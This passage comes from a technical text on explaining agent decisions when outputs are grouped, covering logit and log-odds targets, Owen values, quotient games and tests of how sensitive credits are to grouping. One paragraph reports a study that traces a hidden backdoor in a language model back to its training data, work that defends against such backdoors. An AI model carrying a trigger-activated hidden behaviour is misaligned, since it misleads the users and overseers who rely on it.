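Chess moves are all different, so that study didn't involve duplicate outputs. With duplicates, the score depends heavily on whether the analyst merges them. If we treat the maze logits as action values and explain L1, removing the cheese lowers the preference for L1 from 0.920 to 0.134, and the cheese scores 0.75. If we merge the three left outputs by adding their preferences, the preference for going left falls only from 0.954 to 0.866. Up is then the only other action, so $K = 1$ and the score is 0.16. Without merging, most of the score comes from the agent switching from one way of going left to another.

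SARFA's scores don't divide up a total, so they lack efficiency, and an analyst can't add them over the outputs of a group. But SARFA's relevance term captures changes that the log-odds miss, since a feature can leave the odds of going left unchanged while completely changing the relative probabilities of the other actions.

### The targets side by side

Under these targets, a rare group behaves differently from a rare member of a common group. Log-odds are good at revealing changes in a rare group. If a feature raises the total probability of a group of dangerous commands from one in a million to one in ten thousand, its credit is only 0.0001 when the target is the group probability, but 4.6 when the target is the log-odds.

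Neither a group's probability nor its log-odds reveals much about a rare member of a common group. Suppose one output holds a ten-thousandth of its group's probability, and a feature makes it twenty times as likely relative to the other members. The log-odds rise by at most about 0.002. The summed logits rise by 3.0, and a balance rises by 3.0 divided by the size of the group, up to its scale factor. An analyst who uses log-odds has to explain such an output separately or put it in a smaller group to notice the effect.

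Log-odds attributions also don't add up over outputs, so a table of them isn't enough to try a different grouping later. For Shapley values with a single baseline, the analyst can instead store all the logits for each altered input and use them to compute any target in the table below without running the network again. For integrated gradients, the analyst would need to store every logit and its gradient at each point on the path.

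| Target | Shift invariance | Splitting invariance | Credits add up over outputs | Saturation | Rare members of a common group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed logits | no | no | yes | no | visible, with full weight |
| Log-sum-exp of the group | no | yes | no | no | barely visible |
| Balance | yes | no | yes, with weights set by group size | no | visible, with the same weight as common members |
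| Group log-odds, or contrast of two group probabilities | yes | yes | no | no | barely visible |
| Group probability | yes | yes | yes | near 0 and 1 | barely visible |

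## Owen values and quotient games for grouped inputs and grouped actions

Summed logits, log-odds and the other targets merge outputs. Game theory has a separate theory, built around the Owen value, for merging players who act as a bloc. When an attribution explains an agent's choice, the players are features. One of the theory's theorems concerns adding up the credits in a group, but here it applies to groups of features, so it doesn't justify adding up logits, which are outputs.

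### Players who join one after another

Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value in 1977 to games in which some players have formed unions in advance. A game with unions consists of a set of players $N$, a payoff $v(S)$ for every set of players $S$, and a partition $\mathcal B = \{B_1, \dots, B_m\}$ of the players into unions. A player without partners is a union of one. By convention, $v(\emptyset) = 0$, which an attribution can satisfy by subtracting the target's baseline value from every payoff. This subtraction doesn't change any marginal contribution.

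To compute the Owen value, put the unions in random order, put the members of each union in random order, and let the players join in that sequence. All members of one union join before anyone from the next. A player's Owen value is its average marginal contribution over the orders that this procedure can produce. For a player $i$ in union $B_h$, the formula is

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_R \sum_S \rho_R\, \sigma_S\, \bigl[v(A \cup \{i\}) - v(A)\bigr].$$

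Here $R$ runs over all sets of unions that leave out $B_h$, $S$ runs over all sets of $i$'s partners in $B_h$, and $A$ contains everyone in the unions of $R$ together with the partners in $S$. If $B_h$ has $b$ members, the weights are

$$\rho_R = \frac{1}{m \binom{m-1}{|R|}}, \qquad \sigma_S = \frac{1}{b \binom{b-1}{|S|}}.$$

The weight $\rho_R$ is the probability that exactly the unions in $R$ come before $B_h$, and $\sigma_S$ is the probability that exactly the partners in $S$ come before $i$ within its own union.

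Suppose that an agent in a platform game has to press forward, sprint and jump to cross a gap. The keys are the players, and the payoff is 1 if the pressed keys get the agent across and 0 otherwise. The last key to join gets all the credit, and each key is last in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If forward and sprint form a union, jump can't come between them, which leaves four orders:

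| Order of joining | Gets the credit if the agent needs all three keys | Gets the credit if any two keys suffice |
|---|---|---|
| forward, sprint, jump | jump | sprint |
| sprint, forward, jump | jump | forward |
| jump, forward, sprint | sprint | forward |
| jump, sprint, forward | forward | sprint |

When the agent needs all three keys, the Owen values are 1/4 for forward, 1/4 for sprint and 1/2 for jump. In the last column, the gap is easier to cross, and any two keys are enough. Each key again has a Shapley value of 1/3, but the Owen values are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Jump never makes a difference because the agent can cross with just forward and sprint, and jump never joins between them.

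Casajus (2006), in *An efficient value for TU games with a cooperation structure*, motivates the Owen value with this second game, adding a fourth, idle player who contributes nothing. Putting the idle player in the union changes nobody's Owen value. Casajus sees this as a weakness because, if the two partners can form their bloc only through the idle player, one could argue that it deserves some credit, but a partition cannot represent this dependence. His own value uses a network of links instead, and gives the idle player 1/6 and the two partners 5/12 each.

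### The quotient game

In the quotient game, each union is a single player, and $M = \{1, \dots, m\}$ is the set of these players. A set $R$ of unions has the payoff of all the players in them:

$$v^{\mathcal B}(R) = v\Bigl(\bigcup_{r \in R} B_r\Bigr).$$

The quotient game property connects this game to the Owen value:

$$\sum_{i \in B_p} \mathrm{Ow}_i(N, v, \mathcal B) = \mathrm{Sh}_p(M, v^{\mathcal B}).$$

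The Owen values of the players in a union $B_p$ add up to the union's Shapley value in the quotient game. In any order the procedure can produce, the members of $B_p$ join one after another, so their marginal contributions telescope to $v(Q \cup B_p) - v(Q)$, where $Q$ is the set of players who join before them. This difference is the union's marginal contribution in the quotient game. Since all orders of the unions are equally likely, the average of this contribution is the union's Shapley value in that game.

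In the game where the agent needs all three keys, the quotient game has two players, forward-with-sprint and jump. Neither is any use without the other, so each gets 1/2, and forward and sprint get 1/4 each within their union. If any two keys are enough, the agent can cross with forward and sprint alone, so their union gets 1.

Some other values for unions lack this property. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contribution over all sets of other players, weighting each set equally. The Banzhaf–Owen value does the same for sets of unions and for sets of partners within a union. Suppose the agent needs four keys and three of them form a union. Each member's contribution is 1 only if the fourth key and both partners are present, so its Banzhaf–Owen value is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = \tfrac18$. The three values add up to 3/8, but the union's Banzhaf value in the quotient game is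 1/2.

### Owen's axioms and the origin of unions

Owen proved that his value is the only one that satisfies five axioms, which He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, restate alongside new ones. Three carry over from the Shapley value: efficiency, the null-player axiom, and additivity, which is linearity for plain sums of payoffs, here with the unions held fixed. The other two adapt symmetry to unions:

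- *Symmetry within unions*: two members of the same union get equal credit if their marginal contributions are always equal.
- *Symmetry between unions*: two unions get equal totals if they are interchangeable in the quotient game.

Symmetry between unions is the axiom to think about before using the Owen value. Under this axiom, a union's credit doesn't depend on how many keys it has. If forward and sprint form one union, jump forms another, and the agent needs all three keys, jump gets as much credit as forward and sprint together.

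Casajus comments that additivity "does not reflect any fairness considerations", and the Owen value can be characterized without it. According to He and colleagues, Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya replaced both additivity and the null-player axiom with marginality, which requires a player with the same marginal contributions in two games to get the same credit in both.

Owen took the unions as given. Hart and Kurz (1983), in *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, asked which unions would form. They gave the Owen value alternative axioms, used it to measure what each player gets under a given partition, and called a partition stable if no group of players gains by leaving it. Whether leaving pays depends on how the others react, so they defined four kinds of stability, which Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates without the intermediate games of the original definitions:

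- Under α-stability, players leave only if they have an arrangement that benefits them however everyone else regroups.
- Under β-stability, they leave if they have a profitable answer to each way in which the others might regroup.
- Under γ-stability, they expect the partners they abandon to split up into single players.
- Under δ-stability, they expect those partners to stay together.

In the game where the agent needs all three keys, each key gets 1/3 if they form one union. If forward leaves and the other two stay together, forward gets 1/2, so the union isn't δ-stable. If the other two split up when forward leaves, forward still gets 1/3 and gains nothing by leaving, so the union is γ-stable.

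Keys and pixels don't form unions by choice, so an analyst can't select unions by asking which ones would last. The unions still affect the credits, because if sprint and jump were in a union, forward would get the 1/2 that jump had before. An analyst who uses the Owen value therefore needs to justify the unions without relying on the credits they produce.

### Why merging changes the shares

Any payoff is a sum of terms called Harsanyi dividends. The dividend $\lambda_T$ of a set $T$ is the part of the payoff that appears only when all of $T$ is present, so that

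$$v(S) = \sum_{\emptyset \neq T \subseteq S} \lambda_T.$$

The Shapley value divides the dividend of each coalition $T$ equally among the players in $T$. The Owen value divides it equally among the unions that have members in $T$, and then divides each union's share equally among its members in $T$.

This makes it easy to calculate what two players gain or lose by merging. Take a dividend of a set with $t$ players that includes both of them. Before the merger they get $2/t$ of it, and afterwards the merged player gets $1/(t-1)$. Their joint credit therefore changes by

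$$-\sum_{T \ni i,j} \frac{t-2}{t(t-1)}\, \lambda_T.$$

If the agent needs all three keys, the only dividend is 1, for the three keys together. The formula gives a change of −1/6, so merging forward and sprint lowers their joint credit from 2/3 to 1/2. If any two keys suffice, each pair has a dividend of 1. These dividends sum to 3, but all three keys together are worth only 1, so the dividend of the full set is −2. Merging then raises the joint credit by 1/3, from 2/3 to 1. Merging two players therefore lowers their joint credit when they are complements to the rest and raises it when they can replace the rest. It does not change the credit they get from a dividend that involves only the two of them.

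Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, call a rule merging-proof if no set of players gains by merging, and splitting-proof if no player gains by splitting. They show that the Shapley value is neither. In one example, sets of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. The Shapley value gives two players 9/2 in total, but 14/3 if they merge. Each three-player set has dividend 0 and the four-player set has dividend −1, so the formula above also gives a gain of 1/6.

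In 1977, John Harsanyi noticed that two players who merge into one bargaining unit tend to weaken their position, which became known as the joint-bargaining paradox.

Lehrer (1988) found that merging two players never lowers their combined Banzhaf value. The dividends show that it leaves this value unchanged. Each member of a $t$-player set $T$ gets $\lambda_T/2^{t-1}$ from the set's dividend $\lambda_T$, so two members together get $\lambda_T/2^{t-2}$. The merged player gets the same amount because the set now has one fewer player. However, Banzhaf values don't add up to the payoff, which is a drawback for attribution. In the two key games, the payoff is 1, but the Banzhaf values sum to 3/4 when the agent needs all three keys and to 3/2 when any two suffice.

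Haller (1994) studied two kinds of agreement between a pair of players. A proxy agreement is much like a merger. Under an association agreement, both players count as present as soon as either joins. If forward and sprint made an association agreement in the game where the agent needs all three keys, jump would get 2/3 and they would get 1/6 each. This is even less than they would get by merging, because jump can now complete the set after only one of them has joined.

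Derks and Tijs (2000) let every union in a partition merge at once and gave conditions under which a union's Shapley value rises.

Knudsen and Østerdal prove that no anonymous rule can be both merging-proof and splitting-proof. A rule is anonymous if the credits depend on what the players contribute and not on their names. The proof uses three players who are worth 1, 1 and 2 alone. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 4, each other pair is worth 3, and all three are worth 6. If a rule had both properties, merging could never change a group's total, which leads to a contradiction.

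1. Merge players 1 and 2. The merged player is worth 4 alone, player 3 is worth 2, and the total is 6. The same game results from merging two of three identical players who are worth 2 each and produce nothing extra together. In that game each identical player gets 2, so players 1 and 2 must get 4 between them. They are interchangeable, so each gets 2.
2. Merge players 2 and 3. The merged player is worth 3 alone, player 1 is worth 1, and the total is 6. The same game results from merging three of four identical players whose sets are worth 1, 2, 3 and 6 by size. There each player gets 1.5, so player 1 must get 1.5 and not 2.

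The journal version, *Merging and Splitting in Cooperative Games* (2012), describes such mergers and splits as ways to manipulate an allocation rule. In an attribution, the analyst merges or splits players by choosing how finely to divide the features. The proof shows that no anonymous rule that divides the whole payoff can make a group's credit independent of that choice in every game. Splitting one output into several copies, however, doesn't change the group's probability, because the probabilities of outputs always add up, whereas the payoffs of players often don't.

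### Three ways to credit a group of features

Many features carry overlapping information. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, point out that attribution methods can spread one meaningful contribution over many dependent features until each share is tiny. Important features then sink to the bottom of the ranking, below less useful ones that happen to be independent. To avoid this, they cluster features by a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear relationships, and compare three ways to credit each cluster:

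- add the credits that its features get on their own;
- make each group a player and compute its value in the quotient game;
- use a value that takes account of unions, such as the Owen value, and add the resulting credits within each group.

By the quotient game property, the Owen values of the features in a group always sum to the group's Shapley value in the quotient game. The Owen values also show how that total is divided among the features. Adding ordinary Shapley values can give a different total, as it did for forward and sprint.

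The target affects whether a group's summed Shapley values differ from its value in the quotient game. The driving agent's log-odds of braking were $d + 4p + 4ip$, where $d$ is dim light, $p$ is pedestrian and $i$ is ice. Suppose an analyst groups dim light and ice as "driving conditions". With log-odds as the target, their Shapley values add up to 1 + 2 = 3, and the quotient game also gives 3, because no dividend involves all three features. With the probability of braking as the target, the Shapley values add up to 0.1226 and the quotient game gives 0.1245. These differ because the probability levels off near 1, which creates a small three-way dividend.

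Miroshnikov and colleagues are mainly concerned with stability, meaning that two models with nearly the same outputs on real data should get nearly the same explanations. Marginal removal doesn't guarantee this because it also runs the models on input combinations that never occur.

For example, suppose two sensors always agree, a third feature is independent of them, and each of the three is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One model computes $x_1x_2x_3$ and another returns $x_3$. Their outputs are identical on real data, since $x_1x_2 = 1$. But with marginal removal and all features equal to 1, the Shapley values of the two sensors add up to 1/3 in the first model and 0 in the second. The sensors get credit in the first model only because the calculation includes cases where they disagree. In the quotient game, which keeps or removes both sensors together, the pair gets 0 and the third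 feature gets 1 in both models.

Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version. If the groups are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, so the missing groups have the same distribution whether the analyst draws them marginally or conditionally. The marginal and conditional quotient games are then identical, so the marginal game is as stable as the conditional one. This holds approximately when the groups are weakly dependent. The guarantee covers group totals but not the credits of individual features, because the Owen value still divides credit among dependent features within a group.

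One of their examples has the target $x_2x_3$, which does not include $x_1$. The input $x_1$ depends on $x_2$, $x_3$ is independent of both, and all three have mean zero. In the extreme case, $x_1$ is an exact copy of $x_2$. With marginal removal, the group of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets half of the product. With conditional removal, the group's Shapley values add up to only a third, because knowing either copy is as good as knowing both. Forward and sprint got a third under an association agreement for the same reason. The quotient game gives the group half with either removal method.

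Grouping also saves computation. With 40 features in eight groups of five, an exact Shapley calculation involves $2^{40}$ sets of features, or about a trillion, while the quotient game has 256 sets of groups. The Owen values for the features of one group take on the order of $2^{8+5} = 8192$ evaluations. For larger problems, *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) estimates such values from random draws, each consisting of a set of groups, a set of features within the group being explained and a background observation. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws, so halving it takes four times as many.

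### Categories as unions

Networks often receive a categorical feature in one-hot encoding, as several columns with a 1 in the column for the current value and 0 in the others. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) names categorical features as a natural use for values with unions.

Suppose that a game agent is in a forest, a cave or a village. The baseline is the forest and the situation to explain is the cave. Two networks compute

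$$T = \text{forest} + 2\,\text{cave} \qquad\text{and}\qquad T' = 3 - 2\,\text{forest} - \text{cave} - 3\,\text{village}.$$

The networks $T$ and $T'$ both give 1 in the forest, 2 in the cave and 0 in the village, so they agree on every input that can occur. Moving from forest to cave changes the forest column from 1 to 0 and the cave column from 0 to 1. The forest and cave columns get credits of −1 and 2 in $T$, but 2 and −1 in $T'$. If the three columns form a union, the union's credit is 1 in both networks.

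The individual credits are arbitrary for the same reason that individual logits are. Three columns describe a choice with only two degrees of freedom, so different formulas can agree on every real input. In this linear example, adding the columns' credits also gives 1. But if the category interacts with other features, ordinary Shapley values depend on how the network responds to impossible inputs, such as a place that is both forest and cave, and adding the values may not remove this dependence. The quotient game avoids such inputs because it always switches all the columns together.

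### Crediting keys for an outcome

The theory of unions applies to any kind of player. The players are features when an analyst explains an agent's choice, and keys when the analyst explains what that choice achieved. Apart from mouse movement, each of the Minecraft agent's joint outputs is a set of keys, which corresponds to a coalition. With a simulator that can restore a saved state, the analyst can press every relevant set of keys from the same state, record whether the agent crosses the gap, and compute Shapley or Owen values. These credits show which keys mattered for crossing, but not what the agent saw that made it press them.

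Players can also be changes that the analyst switches on one by one. Koh (2026), in *Model-agnostic decomposition of the difference in mean response between two groups*, uses such players to study why average body mass index differs between men in the UK and the US. One player is the switch from one country's model for predicting body mass index to the other's. Each remaining player is a switch in the values of one covariate, here the abundance of a type of gut microbe. The model switch is a union by itself, and the covariate switches form a second union. The quotient game assigns each union a share of the difference in average body mass index, and the Owen value then divides the covariate union's share among the microbes.

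The same design would work for comparing two versions of an agent. Suppose that the old version went left 40% of the time on the old levels and would have gone left 60% of the time on the new levels. The new version goes left 50% of the time on the old levels and 90% on the new ones. The quotient game gives the new version

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(0.5 - 0.4) + (0.9 - 0.6)\bigr] = 0.2$$

of the increase, and the new levels get the remaining 0.3. The analyst could then divide the 0.3 among features of the levels. In this calculation, "goes left" is already a single event whose frequency is the group probability, so the analyst has chosen how to combine the left outputs before the game begins.

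### Grouped outputs change the payoff

Let $v_a(S)$ be the payoff when the target is the logit of output $a$ and only the features in $S$ are present. For a union of features $B$ and an action group $G$, an analyst might compute either of these sums:

$$\sum_{i \in B} \mathrm{Ow}_i(v_a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{a \in G} \mathrm{Ow}_i(v_a).$$

The sum on the left adds the credits of several features for one output. By the quotient game property, it equals the union's credit in the quotient game. The sum on the right adds one feature's credits for several outputs, each with its own payoff. The quotient game property relates two ways of dividing the same payoff, so it gives no reason to think that the sum of several logits represents the choice to go left.

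An analyst could instead treat the outputs as players and define the payoff of a set of outputs as the probability that the agent picks one of them. This game is additive, so each output gets its own probability and a union $G$ gets $P_G$. The result is correct but unhelpful because it divides the policy's probability among the outputs and gives no credit to any feature.

Linearity does hold for sums over outputs. Take any value of the form

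$$h_i[v] = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} w_i(S)\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where the weights $w_i(S)$ don't depend on the payoff. Substituting $\sum_a \lambda_a v_a$ for $v$ and changing the order of summation gives

$$h_i\Bigl[\sum_a \lambda_a v_a\Bigr] = \sum_a \lambda_a\, h_i[v_a].$$

The Shapley and Banzhaf values have this form. So does the Owen value, whose weights depend only on the unions. If the unions are fixed, an analyst can therefore add the logits before or after computing Owen values. Combining this with the quotient game property gives

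$$\sum_{i \in B_p} \mathrm{Ow}_i\Bigl(\sum_{a \in G} v_a\Bigr) = \sum_{a \in G} \mathrm{Sh}_p\bigl(M, v_a^{\mathcal B}\bigr),$$

so merging the features and summing the logits can also happen in either order.

The unions have to be the same for every output if the summed credits are to be Owen values for the summed logits. Suppose three features affect two outputs. The first output's logit rises by 1 only if all three features are present, and the second's rises by 1 if at least two are. With features 1 and 2 in a union, the Owen values for the summed logits are 0.75, 0.75 and 0.5. With features 2 and 3 in a union, they are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. If an analyst clusters the features separately for each output, and groups features 1 and 2 for the first but features 2 and 3 for the second, the summed credits are 0.25, 0.75 and 1. No partition of the features gives these credits for the summed logits.

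With fixed unions, the identity holds for all weights $\lambda_a$, including those that give the summed left logits, the left logits minus the right logits, or a random mixture of unrelated outputs. It therefore gives no reason to prefer one target over another, and summed logits keep their shift and duplicate problems whichever linear value is used to attribute them.

The group log-odds is a nonlinear function of the logits, so the order of the steps matters. In the maze with the cheese and the wall, an analyst could compute the log-odds of each left output against all other outputs, find the Shapley values for each, and add them up:

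| Target | Cheese | Wall |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of L1 alone | 4.08 | −0.54 |
| Log-odds of L2 alone | −3.74 | 0.77 |
| Log-odds of L3 alone | −3.74 | 0.77 |
| Sum of the three rows above | −3.39 | 1.00 |
| Log-odds of going left | 1.54 | 0.39 |

Adding the credits gives the cheese the wrong sign again, because the sum counts its negative effects on L2 and L3 twice and treats a switch from one left output to another as a loss.

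An analyst can still combine the group log-odds with unions of features. For each set of features that the Owen formula requires, the analyst computes all the logits, converts them to the log-odds of the whole action group, and uses the result as the payoff. The quotient game property holds for this payoff, as for any other. The unions determine how the features share the change in log-odds, but not its size.

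## Measuring how much the grouping decides

In the maze example, changing the target moved the cheese's credit for going left from −1 to 1.54, while the wall's credit stayed positive. An analyst can measure this sensitivity for any agent, and can sometimes prove that the sign of a feature's credit doesn't depend on how the outputs within a group are weighted.

### A check with the targets fixed in advance

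The check has five steps:

1. State the question, and list every grouping and aggregation that could reasonably answer it.
2. Fix the features, the baseline, the removal method and the situations to explain.
3. Choose one target for the main explanation.
4. Compute the attribution for every target on the list, using the same altered inputs.
5. Compare each alternative with the main explanation, and report the share of credits that change sign, the correlation between the two rankings, and the overlap between their top features.

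The analyst has to list the groupings before seeing the results, or they could leave out groupings that give awkward ones. The baseline has to stay the same across groupings so that readers can tell how much of a disagreement came from the grouping.

Suppose the list for the maze has four aggregations and two groupings, one that keeps the duplicates L2 and L3 separate and one that merges them first. Each cell gives the Shapley values of the cheese and the wall.

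| Aggregation | L2 and L3 separate | L2 and L3 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Summed left logits | −1, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Balance between left and up | −0.33, 0.67 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Group log-odds | 1.54, 0.39 | 1.54, 0.39 |
| Group probability | 0.146, 0.058 | 0.146, 0.058 |

If the log-odds are the main target, there are five distinct alternatives, since merging duplicates doesn't affect the last two rows. The cheese's credit changes sign under two of the five and the wall's under none, so 2 of 10 credits change sign. Counting the repeated cells as extra alternatives would lower the rate to 2 of 14 without adding any information.

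Both sign changes come from targets that give the left outputs equal weight and leave the duplicates unmerged. An analyst who rules out such targets would report a rate of zero. Both rates are worth reporting, because the higher one shows how far a careless choice could mislead and the lower one shows how much doubt remains after a careful one.

Logits and probabilities have different units, so the sizes of the credits aren't comparable across rows, but rankings are. For the driving agent, the log-odds of braking ranked the pedestrian first, ice second and dim light third, while the probability swapped the last two. With $d_i$ for the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

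$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times 8} = 0.5.$$

The two targets' top-two feature sets share one feature, an overlap of 1/2. This is the lowest possible overlap, because two pairs drawn from three features always share at least one. Two random sets of $k$ features out of $n$ share a fraction $k/n$ of their members on average, and a report should give this figure next to the measured overlap.

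Individual pixels are poor units for this comparison. If two maps highlight the same coin one pixel apart, a viewer sees no difference, but their top pixels may overlap very little. Merging pixels into objects before comparing the maps helps.

Small credits can also change sign through sampling noise. The analyst can estimate how often this happens by repeating the main attribution with new random draws and counting how often signs differ between repeats. To exclude small credits, the analyst can also set a threshold in advance, such as counting a sign change only if the feature has at least 5% of the total absolute credit under both targets.

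Integrated gradients, a different attribution method, gives 1.67 and 0.27 for the maze log-odds, with the same signs and order as the Shapley values. The choice of target therefore matters more in this example than the choice between these two methods.

Agreement between targets can be misleading if they share a fault. If the maze network added 10 to every logit whenever there is cheese, the cheese would get a credit of 13 for the logit of L1, 29 for the summed left logits and 21 for the sum after merging. The cheese would get the most credit for all three targets, but only because each includes the shift. Explaining the opposing action would reveal the problem, since the cheese would also get a credit of 10 for the logit of going up.

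### When the sign is safe

For some features, the analyst can establish the sign of the log-odds credit without knowing how the agent divides probability within each group. Let $\Delta_a$ be the change in logit $a$ when feature $i$ joins a set of features $S$. Let $m_S$ be the smallest change inside the action group $G$, and $M_S$ the largest change outside it:

$$m_S = \min_{a \in G} \Delta_a, \qquad M_S = \max_{b \notin G} \Delta_b.$$

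Every logit in the group changes by at least $m_S$, so

$$\sum_{a \in G} e^{z_a + \Delta_a} \;\ge\; e^{m_S} \sum_{a \in G} e^{z_a}.$$

Taking logarithms shows that the group's log-sum-exp $\ell_G$ rises by at least $m_S$. By the same argument, the log-sum-exp of the outputs outside rises by at most $M_S$. The log-odds are the difference between the two, so

$$\Lambda_G(S \cup \{i\}) - \Lambda_G(S) \;\ge\; m_S - M_S.$$

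If, for every set $S$, the feature raises every logit in the group by more than it raises any logit outside, then all its marginal contributions are positive. So is its Shapley value, because it is an average of those contributions.

Swapping the minimum and maximum gives an upper bound. Averaging both bounds over the sets $S$, with the Shapley weights, gives a range that must contain the log-odds credit. The logits in the two small examples are linear and the outside logit is always 0, so the ranges are easy to read off:

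| Feature | Changes in the left logits | Range for the log-odds credit | Actual credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the game | 1, 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 |
| Monster in the game | 1, −2 | −2 to 1 | 0.36 |
| Cheese in the maze | 3, −2, −2 | −2 to 3 | 1.54 |
| Wall in the maze | 0, 1, 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.39 |

The coin's credit is the same for any weights. The wall's credit can't be negative, and it is zero only if L1 has all the weight. The credit for the monster and the cheese can be positive or negative depending on the weights, so an explanation that mentions them needs a justification for its weights.

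The condition also determines the sign for any target defined as a weighted average of the logits inside the group minus a weighted average of those outside, with fixed weights. The same holds for the group probability, because it rises whenever the log-odds rise. The condition doesn't determine the sign for summed logits, since a feature can lower every logit in the group while lowering the outside logits even more.

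If $m_S - M_S$ is positive only on average over the sets $S$, the log-odds credit is still positive, but the group probability's credit may not be, because some sets influence it more than others.

The same reasoning applies to the Owen value, which averages marginal contributions over fewer orders. For integrated gradients, the analyst compares the logits' gradients, each multiplied by the feature's change from the baseline, at every point on the path. The condition doesn't work for conditional removal, because learning one feature's value changes which situations the average includes. The payoff can then fall even if the feature itself pushes every logit in the right direction.

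With 15 features, the analyst can run the network on all 32,768 sets of features, which is enough to check the guarantee for every feature. With many more features, the analyst has to sample sets. A single violation means the guarantee doesn't hold, but finding none in a sample doesn't prove that it does.

Large groups rarely meet the condition, because a single unused output can break it. The analyst can relax it by ignoring rare outputs. If the outputs kept from the group hold at least a fraction $1 - \epsilon$ of its probability before the feature joins, the group's log-sum-exp rises by at least their smallest change plus $\ln(1 - \epsilon)$. Outside the group, the kept outputs must hold that fraction after the feature joins, and the upper bound on the rise in the outside log-sum-exp increases by $-\ln(1 - \epsilon)$. In the Minecraft example, the attack combination in use held 90% of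 the attack probability, and its logit rose by 5. Ignoring the other combinations gives a lower bound of $5 + \ln 0.9 = 4.89$, compared with the true rise of 4.90.

### Evidence from neighbouring choices

The experiments below vary choices related to grouping, such as which number to explain or how to represent the features. None of them varies an agent's output groups while holding everything else fixed, so they offer only indirect evidence about grouping.

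The closest comparison comes from activation patching, a way to find which parts of a network matter for an answer. The researcher runs a language model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its activations. The researcher then runs the model on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but restores one component's activations from the original run. If the model answers "Paris" again, that component matters.

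The result depends on how the researcher measures "brings back". *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared two measures, the probability of the right answer and the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. It used 145 pairs of factual prompts on GPT-2 XL to test whether the last token of the subject mattered more than its middle tokens. The table gives the ratio of the effects at the last token to those at the middle tokens.

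| Corruption | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the subject with a similar one | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Add random noise to the subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With noise, the two measures disagree about which tokens matter more.

In another task, GPT-2 small had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found two attention heads that make the model worse at this. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the second "John", they detected both heads using the logit difference, but only one using the probability of the right name. Corruption had already reduced that probability to 0.03 on average, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Restoring the missed head lowered it by 0.022, which was below the detection cut-off of 0.027. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones,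 the probability fell to 0.0005, and they detected neither head using it.

They recommend the logit difference for this reason, and because it cancels the effect of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. The results are good evidence that probabilities can hide effects near zero. They are weaker evidence about groups of outputs, since the task has two competing names and the logit difference compares just those, while an agent with thousands of outputs has no obvious pair to compare.

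The choice of target can matter even more when researchers trace a model's behaviour to its training data. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests methods for finding the training examples behind a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One method, which compares gradients, went from slightly worse than chance to clearly useful because the researchers changed the number it explained. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks an example that contributed to the backdoor above one that didn't, was 0.447 when the target was the loss on the whole response, 0.549 for the answer's logit and 0.728 for the answer's margin. Random ranking scored 0.508.

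In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues studied tabular data, keeping the model fixed while varying how they represented its features. SHAP is a widely used implementation of Shapley values. In one case from US census data, age was the most important feature in a prediction of someone's income, with a weight of 0.99. When they divided age into 12 equal ranges, its weight fell to 0.37 and its rank to fifth. The rank of age moved by as many as 20 places in some cases. Merging White and Black people, or White and Asian people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to almost nothing.

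Hwang and colleagues show that a company could search for age ranges that hide discrimination while barely changing the predictions. Their study concerns inputs, but a company could search for convenient action groups in the same way and with the same incentive, which is another reason to fix the list of groupings before seeing the results.

*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence from agents. Its method, VisionMask, trains a network to draw a separate map of important pixels for each action. The agent should still choose the same action when it sees only the pixels on that action's map, while the maps of the other actions should make it less likely to choose that action. VisionMask contrasts the chosen action with each alternative separately, whereas Explainer, an earlier method for image classifiers, merges all the alternatives into one group.

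The table compares them in six environments. "Same action" is the percentage of cases in which the agent makes the same choice when it sees only the highlighted pixels. "Insertion" measures how quickly the chosen action's probability recovers as pixels return in order of importance, and higher scores are better.

| Environment | Same action: Explainer | Same action: VisionMask | Insertion: Explainer | Insertion: VisionMask |
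|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros | 92.2 | 95.9 | 49.0 | 67.6 |
| Enduro | 90.2 | 98.7 | 33.1 | 41.2 |
| Seaquest | 95.3 | 99.6 | 30.0 | 34.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 97.6 | 98.7 | 59.2 | 62.8 |
| VizDoom | 84.2 | 87.8 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Highway driving | 95.0 | 98.1 | 24.4 | 25.8 |

VisionMask does better throughout, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the methods also differ in other parts of their training. Zuo and colleagues removed one difference by training VisionMask with Explainer's penalty on the size of the highlighted area, and on Super Mario Bros it still scored 95.6 and 64.3. When trained only on the contrast between actions, it scored 96.7 and 56.7, so the contrast probably explains only part of the gap.

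Duplicate outputs would distort this kind of contrast, as they do SARFA's scores. If an agent had two outputs for going left, training would push the map for one output away from anything that favours the other. The analyst should therefore merge them first.

### One maze network, two summaries

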